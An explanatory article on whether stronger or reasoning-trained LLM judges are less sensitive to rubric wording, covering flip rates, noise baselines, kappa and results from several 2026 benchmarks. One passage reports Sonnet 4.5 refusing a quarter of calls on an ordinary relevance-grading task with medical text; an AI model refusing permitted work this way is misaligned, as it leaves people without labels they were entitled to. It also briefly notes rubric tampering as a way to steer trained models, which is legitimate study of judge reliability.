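# Whether stronger and reasoning-trained judge models are less sensitive to rubric wording

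## What does it mean for a judge to be sensitive to rubric wording?

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to write replies to prompts. For years, developers paid people to assess these replies, but they now give much of this work to a second language model, called a judge. The judge receives one answer, or two side by side, together with instructions, and returns a score, a label such as SAFE or UNSAFE, or a choice between the two answers. In *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how judges react to rephrased instructions, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) attribute the switch to low cost, speed and decent average agreement with human preferences.

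The instructions include a rubric, which consists of the written criteria, the definitions of the scores and the rules for applying them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires a rubric to state its criteria in ordinary language, organize them, split them into independent units, and word each unit so that another grader could check it and reach the same result. A rubric can be a five-point scale for how coherent a summary is, or a long list of yes-or-no checks.

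A safety policy is also a rubric when a judge has to apply it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a six-point policy and a log of actions by an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools. The judges had to answer UNSAFE if the agent had, for instance, helped with something illegal or shared a user's data beyond what the user had authorized.

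A judge is sensitive to rubric wording if its verdicts change when the rubric's wording changes. This is often a defect, but some changes in wording also change the rubric's meaning, and a useful judge has to respond to those.

### How a rubric reaches the trained model

Judges' verdicts matter beyond ranking models because developers also train on them. In AI feedback training, the model being trained writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge uses the rubric to pick the better one. This labels one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen one, without a person having to review either answer.

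*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early version of this approach, in which researchers trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles and no human labels for harm. One stated motive was speed, since developers could change the objective without collecting new human labels. Editing the principles and rerunning the judge produces a new training set. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) explains that labels made under an altered rubric produce a different trained model, because training relies entirely on those labels.

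The arithmetic of a common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes it clear what a single changed label does. For each pair of answers the method minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(\beta M), \qquad M = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same for a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. So $M$ measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer, and training pushes it up. Swap the two labels and $M$ changes sign. The pair now pushes the model the other way, and at the start of training, when $M$ is zero, it pushes exactly as hard. If a hundred similar pairs all pushed in one direction and a reworded rubric flips five of them, the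 early push is worth ninety pairs, not ninety-five.

The practical effect of a few words is harder to measure. The closest thing to a controlled test is in *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which continued training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in two branches with the same answer pairs, settings and random seed. Only the rubric differed, with one branch using seven extra words to tighten a clause about "common knowledge" in a rubric of 234 tokens (word fragments). That branch scored 6.825 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge marks out of ten, while the other scored 6.419. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, the branch with the edit scored 17.80% and the other 18.05%, which is almost no difference.

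Each branch was run only once, so some of the MT-Bench gap could be luck. The experiment is evidence that rubric text can affect a model when it is in context during part of training. More fundamentally, it doesn't estimate how many labels a judge would have flipped, because the labels stayed fixed and no judge relabelled anything.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature words above answers without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality prompt, so a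 small quirk in the scoring affected answers well beyond those the developers had meant it for. OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal", so the scorer may not have been a judge with a rubric.

### Two kinds of edit

Take an invented rubric for a customer-service assistant:

> The assistant must not reveal a customer's personal details to anyone else. Mark the answer UNSAFE if it contains any violation of this rule.

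Now suppose a stranger asks for a customer's address, and consider three possible answers under three versions of the rubric.

| Answer to the stranger | Original rubric | "must not reveal" becomes "is prohibited from revealing" | "any violation" becomes "clear and significant violations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the customer's home address | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Withholds the address but lets slip the customer's first name | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | SAFE |
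| Declines and discloses nothing | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE |

The change to "is prohibited from revealing" is a wording-only edit because it leaves every criterion and threshold unchanged. A good judge returns the same three verdicts as before. The change to "clear and significant violations" is a meaning-changing edit because it raises the bar for what counts as a violation. A good judge now passes the answer with the first name, but still fails the one with the home address and still passes the one that disclosed nothing. Failing the last answer would be a stranger mistake than passing the one with the home address.

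Both phrase changes come from Weng and colleagues, who use them to illustrate the same contrast. Neither edit changes more than a few words, so the size of an edit doesn't indicate what kind of edit it is.

Deciding whether an edit preserves a rubric's meaning is harder than the example suggests. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each rewritten policy with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who carries the burden of proof, the default verdict in cases of doubt, and how severe an act must be to count. A rewrite passed as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged, and 97% of the rewrites intended to be equivalent passed on the first attempt.

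That procedure is strict by the standards of this literature, but it doesn't cleanly separate rewording from changes in meaning. One of their worked examples turns "verified authorization" into "confirmed consent", and a lawyer might well object that someone other than the person concerned can authorize a disclosure. Annotators also judged that 30% of the rewrites intended to shift the meaning, for instance by softening "must not" to "should avoid", had preserved everything.

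Bellibatlu and colleagues use shorter instructions, which leave less room for accidental changes in meaning. In one pair, the two versions are "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They used a program to check that both versions allow the same answers and are worded in the same direction, but they acknowledge that no independent reader scored the pairs for equivalence. Some of what studies count as instability may therefore be judges reacting to real differences in meaning that the experimenters missed.

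### Invariance and responsiveness

Write $J(r, x)$ for the verdict of judge $J$ on answer $x$ under rubric $r$. The judge is invariant if $J(r', x) = J(r, x)$ whenever $r'$ changes the wording of $r$ but not its meaning. It is responsive if, after an edit that changes the meaning, its verdicts change in the intended direction on the answers that the new rubric treats differently. Weng and colleagues add that the amount of change should be proportional to the shift in the threshold. This is sensible but much harder to check, since it requires knowing how many verdicts should have changed.

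The usual measurement for both is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differs between two versions of the prompt. After a wording-only edit a good judge has a flip rate near zero. After a meaning-changing edit it has whatever rate the change calls for, which may be large. (Judges also contradict themselves when given the identical prompt twice, so a raw flip rate needs a correction for that noise.)

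A judge is invariant to a change in rubric wording if its verdict stays the same, even if the score it prints changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" while the criteria stayed the same. A judge that follows the definitions should then give an excellent answer a 1 instead of a 5. They convert each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$ and compare it with the score on the original scale.

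A judge can be invariant to wording and still be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues score a judge by how often it gives the same decision under two phrasings, so a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way both times gets a perfect 1.0. They intended this, since consistency and correctness are separate questions.

Since a judge can have either property without the other, there are four possible judges.

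| Judge | After a wording-only edit | After a meaning-changing edit | Worth as a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant and responsive | Verdicts stay | Verdicts move as intended | Applies what the rubric means |
| Invariant only (ignores the rubric) | Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay | Steady but useless |
| Responsive only (reacts to everything) | Verdicts move | Verdicts move as intended | Follows the rubric, along with accidents of phrasing |
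| Neither | Verdicts move | Verdicts stay, or move at random | Misses real changes while reacting to cosmetic ones |

A judge model could plausibly ignore its rubric without printing UNSAFE every time. It might grade each answer by whatever notion of harm it picked up in training and give the supplied policy no weight. Weng and colleagues point out that such a judge trivially passes a test of equivalent rewrites but fails when the threshold moves. A study that only paraphrases the rubric therefore cannot distinguish the best judge from one that ignores the rubric.

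Real judges fall somewhere between the rows. Weng and colleagues place the judges they tested close to the one that reacts to everything, and say they respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". That seems too harsh given their own data. After they allowed for noise, switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did for the same judge.

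### Two expectations about stronger judges

One natural guess is that stronger judges are less sensitive to rubric wording because they understand language better. A stronger model should recognize that "must not" and "is prohibited from" impose the same duty, and so return the same verdict whichever phrase the rubric uses.

The opposite guess is that stronger judges are more sensitive to rubric wording. Developers train newer models to follow instructions closely, and a rubric is an instruction, so a stronger judge should follow every edit more faithfully, including edits that a weaker model would have missed. This guess is more worrying for anyone concerned about rubric tampering.

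A stronger judge can be less sensitive to a rubric's wording and more sensitive to its meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wording-only edit should change none of 100 verdicts and a meaning-changing edit should change 40. A weaker judge changes 12 verdicts after the first edit and 20 of the required 40 after the second. A stronger judge changes 3 and 38, which is better on both edits. Counting the changes after both edits makes the stronger judge look more sensitive to the rubric, with 41 changes against 32. Counting only the changes after the wording-only edit makes it look a quarter as sensitive.

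The guesses conflict in one place, where the boundary between the two kinds of edit is blurred. Weng and colleagues count moving a policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front as an equivalent rewrite. They accept that the move may make some obligations more salient, but hold that a judge should apply the whole policy whatever the order. A very attentive judge might take the order as a hint about emphasis and change a borderline verdict. Whether that is a failure of invariance or a correct reading depends on what the policy's author intended, and a judge usually has only the text.

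### What "stronger" covers

Studies use the word, or something like it, for at least five different things:

- Parameter count, the number of learned weights in the model.
- Model generation, meaning a later release from the same developer. A small model of this year may beat a large one from two years ago.
- Benchmark accuracy, which for a judge means agreement with human labels or known right answers. Accuracy under a single fixed rubric cannot reveal either invariance or responsiveness, because nobody has edited anything.
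- Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate thinking before it answers.
- Reasoning effort, a setting on some reasoning models that controls how much of this thinking they do. It can vary while the model stays the same.

Larger judge models are often more capable, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Kim and colleagues found that the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 coped worse with reversed scales than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks. The 122-billion-parameter model activates only about 10 billion parameters for each token, as the "A10B" in its name indicates, so it is not obvious which of the two should count as larger. Reasoning-trained models also vary in ability. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares ten judges across several tiers of capability, all of them reasoning models, and on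 one task also runs each at low and medium effort.

Comparisons between off-the-shelf models tend to change several of these at once. Weng and colleagues compared four small, cheap judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, with one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is larger and newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The frontier judge's verdicts flipped no more often under equivalent rewrites than under plain repetition. Weng and colleagues warn that one frontier judge cannot establish how invariance relates to capability.

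## How is the effect of wording separated from a judge's own noise?

Weng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompt three times for each log of agent actions, and 6.3% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed. A raw flip rate counts such disagreements as effects of wording.

The raw flip rate can rank judges in the wrong order. Adding the noise back to the pooled results of Weng and colleagues gives a raw flip rate under equivalent rewrites of about 4.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Haiku look steadier. But only 0.7% of Haiku's verdict pairs disagreed when the prompt stayed the same, so nearly all of its flips came from the rewriting. Noise alone could account for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips.

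Weng and colleagues say that without this correction GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable judge. Their pooled numbers don't quite support that, since its raw rate is 7.9%, against 8.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. It would still look about as unstable as those two, although its corrected rate is 1.1%, against 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Why identical prompts give different verdicts

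A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable token. Reruns can differ even at temperature zero, though they should be identical. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons at temperature zero, and all four changed some verdicts.

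Ayyagari suggests three causes of this noise, none of which an outside user of a cloud service can check. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and other people's requests can affect which part. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. A small numerical difference changes the judge's choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a judge that writes an explanation before its verdict has hundreds of places where that can happen.

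At higher temperatures, verdicts also vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a question's verdicts went against its majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions produced most of the disagreement. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for the first position, which GPT-4o-mini had, rather than from chance.

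Flip rates aren't always comparable across papers because definitions differ. Yagubyan measures the share of runs that go against the majority verdict, while Ayyagari measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge returns one verdict 80% of the time and another 20%, the first definition gives a flip rate of 20% and the second gives 32%.

### One subtraction, written three ways

The three main studies of wording all account for noise by measuring how often the judge agrees with itself on an unchanged prompt and subtracting that baseline.

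Bellibatlu and colleagues give each item to the judge four times, twice under each of two wordings. They calculate the wording effect as the agreement between scores under different wordings minus the agreement between scores from identical prompts. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the coherence of summaries, its scores matched 79.2% of the time across wordings and 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated, so the wording effect is −0.206.

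Weng and colleagues measure how often verdicts flip, rather than how often they agree. They subtract the flip rate when the judge is rerun on the original policy from the flip rate when the policy is rewritten, and call the difference the excess flip rate. They estimate the noise by comparing all three pairs among three runs of the original policy. Using six runs instead of three changed the noise estimates by at most 0.4 percentage points.

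Kim and colleagues run the standard rubric twice and the reversed rubric once. Their "floor" is the agreement between the two standard runs, and the floor-normalised deficit is the floor minus the agreement between the standard and reversed scores. They show why the floor matters by comparing Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a set of summaries. Raw agreement after the reversal was almost the same, at 0.808 for Gemma and 0.819 for GPT-5.4. But Gemma's floor was 0.977 and GPT-5.4's was 0.862, so the deficits are 0.169 and 0.042.

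| Study | What it subtracts | Runs used to estimate noise | Sign of a wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Agreement across wordings − repeat agreement | Two under each wording | Negative |
| Weng and colleagues | Flip rate under rewriting − flip rate under rerunning | Three under the original policy | Positive |
| Kim and colleagues | Repeat agreement − agreement after reversing the scale | Two under the standard rubric | Positive |

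A flip rate is one minus an agreement rate, so these are the same subtraction apart from the sign.

### What the subtraction measures

Suppose that a judge, looking at one particular answer, returns verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under wording A and $q_k$ under wording B. Two runs under A agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and two runs under B agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. A run under A and a run under B agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Repeat agreement is the average of the first two, so the wording effect on this item is

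$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Averaging over items gives the quantity that Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate. (The derivation assumes that runs are independent, which fails if the provider returns a stored copy of an earlier reply.)

If a deterministic judge with two possible verdicts changes its verdict on an item from UNSAFE to SAFE when the rubric is reworded, the effect on that item is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = -1$. If a judge instead returns UNSAFE 60% of the time under wording A and 40% under wording B, the effect is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.04 + 0.04) = -0.04$. The second judge's repeat agreement is 52% and its agreement across wordings is 48%.

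In both cases the rewording reversed the judge's more likely verdict, but the measured effect is 25 times smaller for the noisy judge. With two possible verdicts, the effect is minus the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of 0.2 gives an effect of −0.04.

The subtraction is misleading for training labels. Given 100 items of this kind, the noisy judge labels about 60 UNSAFE under wording A and about 40 under wording B. The rewording scores only −0.04, but it produces a net decrease of about 20 UNSAFE labels. The score measures how much agreement drops when the wording changes, and with a noisy judge that drop can be far smaller than the shift in the dataset's labels.

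The same distortion appears over a whole set of items. Suppose the probability of UNSAFE varies evenly from 0 to 100% across items, and a rewording lowers it by five percentage points everywhere. A judge that always returns its more likely verdict changes its verdict only on items where the probability crosses 50%, which is about 5 in 100, so it scores −0.05. A judge that draws its verdicts at random from the same probabilities scores −0.0025. The scores differ twentyfold only because the two judges turn the same probabilities into verdicts differently.

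The formula also never gives a positive number, and it gives zero only if the two wordings lead to identical probabilities on every item. Estimates from a few hundred items can land slightly above zero by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that rejecting an effect of exactly zero mostly shows that a study was big enough. They therefore test whether the effect is larger than 0.02, although they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

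The formula needs reruns under both wordings, but the main measurements in the other two studies rerun only the original rubric. They therefore estimate $\sum_k p_k^2 - \sum_k p_k q_k$, which also includes any difference in how noisy the judge is under the two wordings. If a rewrite moves a judge from 60/40 to 80/20 on some item, the judge agrees with itself 52% of the time under the original wording, and its verdicts under the two wordings agree 56% of the time. The excess flip rate is then −4 percentage points, even though the rewrite moved the judge by 20 points. Kim and colleagues also reran the reversed rubric in a supplementary analysis to see how much the choice of baseline matters.

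In the safety-judge study, Weng and colleagues take the majority of the three original runs as an item's reference verdict. If they score the rewritten version against that majority, noisy judges get a small advantage, because a majority of three varies less than a single run. A judge that returns UNSAFE 90% of the time under both versions would disagree with its own reruns 18% of the time, but with the majority only about 12% of the time. This might be why GPT-5.6 Sol's excess flip rate was negative (−0.8%), and it could be hiding a real wording effect of a point or two.

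### Agreement by chance

Subtracting repeat agreement does nothing about judges that nearly always return the same verdict, which agree with themselves under any wording. Kappa is a correction for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between two sets of verdicts and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a judge labels 100 answers under two wordings, calls 90 of them SAFE each time, and gives 86 of them the same label both times. Two sets of random labels, each 90% SAFE, would match on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of answers. So kappa is $(0.86 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.22$, which is poor. If the judge had called 50 answers SAFE each time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86 matches would give a kappa of 0.72.

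Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two sets of verdicts for chance, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two. The majority verdicts of the two judges that Yagubyan tested agreed 76% of the time with a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance would have produced about 51% agreement.

Scores on a scale also need an adjustment for the size of each change, since 4 to 5 is a smaller move than 1 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance, so the first counts as 1 and the second as 16. On the coherence task of Bellibatlu and colleagues, the median judge gave exactly the same score under both wordings 76% of the time, but the median weighted kappa was 0.82. Most of the changes were by a single point. The researchers also found that none of their judges had collapsed onto one label.

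### Stronger judges are not reliably less noisy

Ayyagari's reruns suggest that noise does not fall steadily as judges improve, so the subtraction may not be more trustworthy for the strongest judges. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. The answers stayed the same across the ten runs, so any variation between runs came from the judge.

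| Judge | Verdict pairs that disagreed, Arena-Hard | Verdict pairs that disagreed, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |

Sonnet 4.5 was about 40 times noisier than Haiku, the smaller, cheaper Claude model one tier below it. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because Ayyagari didn't turn off caching. If the platform returned stored replies more often for Haiku than for Sonnet, Haiku would look steadier than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, so its rate may not be typical.

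Noise also depends on the task, sometimes more than on the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who called Anthropic's service directly, found that Sonnet 4.5 repeated its verdict on 99% of items in both the factuality and coherence tasks. Their prompts ask for a single word or number, whereas Ayyagari's ask for an explanation before the verdict. This seems a plausible reason for the difference, though the host and the questions also differed. Haiku was less consistent in a pilot on 80 prompts, where it compared two Gemini models' answers directly and 2.9% of its verdict pairs disagreed. The comparisons were probably closer there.

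Among the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, some of the newer ones were inconsistent when scoring the coherence of summaries from one to five. Three versions of DeepSeek V4 repeated their own score on 63%, 67% and 74% of summaries, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so on 67%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, repeated its score on all 250. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still the most accurate of the 25 at choosing the more relevant of two passages. On the three tasks with two possible answers, the DeepSeek and GLM judges repeated their answers on 88% to 97% of items.

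Within one model family, noise fell with size. On coherence, Qwen3 repeated its score on 73% of summaries at 8 billion parameters, 78% at 14 billion and 98% at 32 billion. But size evidently isn't enough to predict which of two unrelated judges will be noisier. In the safety study, GPT-5.6 Sol's noise was 6.3%, barely below the 6.8% of the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

### The same judge inside an agent harness

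An agent harness is software that wraps a model so it can carry out tasks, and it often fixes the model's settings for the user. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku 4.5 both through a direct connection and through a harness that sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let them control the temperature.

| Task and connection | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
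| Coherence, direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Coherence, harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |
| Factuality, direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Factuality, harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |

The harness made Haiku less steady on coherence, where a score stayed the same when the rubric was reworded 56% of the time instead of 79%. The wording effect in the last column still shrank, because it is the gap between repeat agreement and agreement across wordings, and repeat agreement fell further. The effect also shrank on the other two tasks, with reductions ranging from 40% to 86% across all three.

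Bellibatlu and colleagues ruled out missing answers, unreadable answers and accidental differences between the repeated prompts. They didn't establish whether the batching, the temperature or something else was responsible, and the result comes from one judge in one harness. Later Sonnet and Opus models in the same harness repeated their coherence scores on 62% and 85% of items, so the larger models had the problem too, but there were no direct runs for comparison. A sensitivity figure from a clean test may therefore not hold in the pipeline where the judge will label data.

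### Refusing to read noisy results

A near-zero wording effect can come from either a steady judge or a noisy one, so Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any cell (one judge on one task) whose repeat agreement is below 0.90. This excludes 11 of 98 cells. They adopted the rule after a discarded pilot in which a wrongly set decoding option lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the whole wording effect vanished.

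Keeping only the cells with high repeat agreement tends to select those with larger wording effects, because the effect is agreement across wordings minus repeat agreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues raise this objection and report the averages with and without the rule. Without it, the average effect shrinks from −0.181 to −0.158 on coherence and from −0.045 to −0.042 on preference, grows from −0.034 to −0.039 on relevance, and stays at −0.057 on factuality. The rule strengthens their main finding, that coherence is the least stable task, but the finding holds without it.

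The 0.90 cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 passed on coherence with repeat agreement of 0.902 and 0.904, but sampling error on 250 items is a few points either way. With two possible verdicts, the formula implies that a judge with repeat agreement $R$ can lose at most $2R - 1$, which is 0.80 at the cut-off and far more than any judge lost. The better reason for caution is that noise and wording probably affect the same items, the close calls, where the squaring shrinks the measured effect most.

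Six of the eleven cells the rule removes are coherence cells, belonging to the three DeepSeek V4 judges, GLM-5.2 and the two smaller Qwen3 models. The DeepSeek and GLM judges had effects between −0.002 and −0.054, and would look very steady without the column for repeat agreement. The two Qwen3 models had effects of −0.168 and −0.204 despite their noise. Noise tends to shrink the effect, so it seems reasonable to count those two as sensitive to wording, but we can learn very little from the small effects of the other four.

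An alternative that takes more compute is to run the judge many times under each wording and compare the majority verdicts. A move from 60/40 to 40/60 would then count as a full reversal. Yagubyan did this for ten questions, with 20 runs under each of two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. This comparison needs its own rerun baseline, because majorities are noisy too. If a judge splits 60/40 on a question, two majorities of 20 runs each will disagree about three times in ten even when the prompt is identical (breaking ties at random).

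## Are larger or newer judges steadier when only the wording changes?

The broadest test is the September 2026 version of JudgeSense, in which Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges on the same 880 items and subtracted each judge's own noise. Newer judges mostly lost less agreement than older ones when the wording changed. Larger judges lost less than smaller ones in some model families but not in others.

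The 880 items belong to four tasks. Judges mark 250 statements as accurate or inaccurate, and score 250 summaries of news articles for coherence from one to five. They also pick the more relevant passage in 250 pairs about COVID-19, and the better chatbot answer in 130 pairs. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately.

Each task had five differently worded instructions, and each item was assigned two of them. Every judge saw a given item with the same two wordings, so no judge got easier rewrites than another. The instructions are very short. One coherence prompt asks the judge to rate a text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent), and another asks how coherent the text is, with the same two ends of the scale. These are minimal rubrics, with one criterion and two defined scores. A rubric of several hundred words has many more places where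 phrasing could matter.

| Task | Judges in the average | Average wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 |

In every 100 judgements, rewording the prompt changed about 18 more coherence scores than repeating it did, and three or four more relevance verdicts. The gap is partly because coherence was scored on a five-point scale, which has more neighbouring scores to move to than the two-option choice used for relevance.

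Coherence is also the best task for comparing judges. The judges' effects on coherence range from −0.062 to −0.332, and a test of 250 items can detect all 19. On relevance, 13 of the 24 effects are too small for the test to detect reliably, so a difference of two or three points between two judges on that task means little.

### Size within one model family

Comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another mixes the effect of size with everything else the companies did differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, all from the same generation. They decline to interpret results from judges whose repeat agreement fell below 0.90, which the table shows in brackets.

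| Task | Wording effect: 8B | 14B | 32B | Same verdict under both wordings: 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.044 | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| Relevance | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.036 | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| Preference | (−0.065) | −0.050 | −0.027 | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Coherence | (−0.168) | (−0.204) | −0.272 | 56% | 58% | 70% |

The researchers conclude only that parameter count did not predict stability in this family on their tasks, and that caution seems right. On factuality, the three effects are almost the same once you allow for sampling error. On relevance, the middle model looks steadiest, but its lead over the 32B model is about eight items out of 250, and the 250 items come from only 50 search topics. The researchers had also planned to compare two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, but the free service they used was too slow to finish the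 comparison.

They also say that the effects do not consistently rise or fall with model size on any task, which slightly overstates their result. On preference, the effect shrinks at each step up in size, although only two of the three values meet their noise rule. On coherence, it grows at each step, but repeat agreement also rises, from 73% to 98%, and noise hides wording effects. The 8B model's apparently smaller effect on coherence is therefore weak evidence that it is steadier.

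In the right half of the table, the larger Qwen3 model (32B) gave the same verdict under both wordings more often on every task. The benchmark counts replies with no usable verdict as disagreements, and these made up 8% of the small model's relevance replies and 11% of its preference replies. Someone who labels a dataset, then rewords the rubric and labels it again, would see fewer changed labels with the 32B model. But the 32B model has no consistent advantage on the wording effect, which measures how many of those changes the new wording caused.

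### Size in other families

Meta's Llama models give a clearer advantage to size, and they repeat themselves almost perfectly on coherence, so noise barely affects the comparison.

| Judge | Coherence | Factuality | Preference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.332 | −0.114 | −0.058 | −0.072 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.220 | −0.048 | −0.015 | −0.046 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.330 | −0.102 | −0.131 | −0.070 |
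| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.222 | −0.080 | −0.058 | −0.022 |

The 70B model lost less agreement than the 8B model on all four tasks. It is also a later release, so the comparison can't separate size from whatever Meta changed between versions 3.1 and 3.3.

Scout and Maverick are a better pair for this purpose, although Bellibatlu and colleagues don't compare them. They belong to the same generation and both use about 17 billion parameters to process each token, but Maverick can choose between 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, while Scout has 16. Maverick was steadier on every task, and its coherence effect was a third smaller than Scout's. Release date can't explain that, but other differences in how Meta trained the two models could.

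The remaining comparisons are weaker. Mistral Medium had smaller effects than Mistral Small on coherence (−0.086 against −0.126), relevance (−0.060 against −0.114) and factuality (−0.092 against −0.114). Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely differed from the smaller Haiku 4.5 on factuality (−0.038 against −0.044). Its effect on coherence was somewhat smaller (−0.162 against −0.206), but the margins of error overlap.

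The larger judge was steadier in the two Llama pairs and somewhat steadier in the Mistral pair, but size made little difference in the Claude pair. Given these results and the Qwen3 results, I expect a much larger judge to be somewhat steadier than a small one from the same family, though probably not on every task.

Larger models can also fail by refusing calls that smaller ones accept. On the relevance task, which contains medical text, Sonnet 4.5 refused 25% of its calls and Opus 4.7 refused 5%, while Haiku refused none. Of the calls Sonnet did attempt, 22% ended without a readable answer. Sonnet's wording effect of −0.158 on that task is therefore weak evidence of how it reads instructions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues set it aside. A rewording can change whether a judge answers at all, which can leave items unlabeled in a training pipeline.

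### Newer releases

The strongest evidence that newer judges are steadier comes from two of Google's fast, cheap models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the later Gemini 3.7 Flash. On coherence, the wording effect shrank from −0.298 with 2.5 Flash to −0.062 with 3.7 Flash.

That comparison slightly overstates the newer model's advantage. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its coherence score only 90% of the time, against 99% for its predecessor, and the extra noise shrinks the measured effect. But it still gave the same score under both wordings for 84% of summaries, compared with 69% for the older model. On factuality, where both models repeated their scores more than 99% of the time, the effect fell from −0.100 to −0.016. So the improvement is real, though the exact ratio on coherence isn't reliable.

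Alibaba's releases don't show the same steady improvement.

| Judge, oldest first | Coherence | Factuality | Preference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.128 | −0.092 | −0.031 | −0.026 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.272 | −0.044 | −0.027 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | −0.152 | −0.038 | −0.031 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | −0.148 | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.208 | (−0.060) | −0.031 | −0.024 |

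On factuality, the effect of wording shrank by two-thirds between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.7, but the value for Qwen3.8 is too noisy to use. On coherence, the oldest model was the steadiest. It also uses the most parameters per token, since Qwen3.6 35B activates only about 3 billion, so the table does not separate the effects of model size and age.

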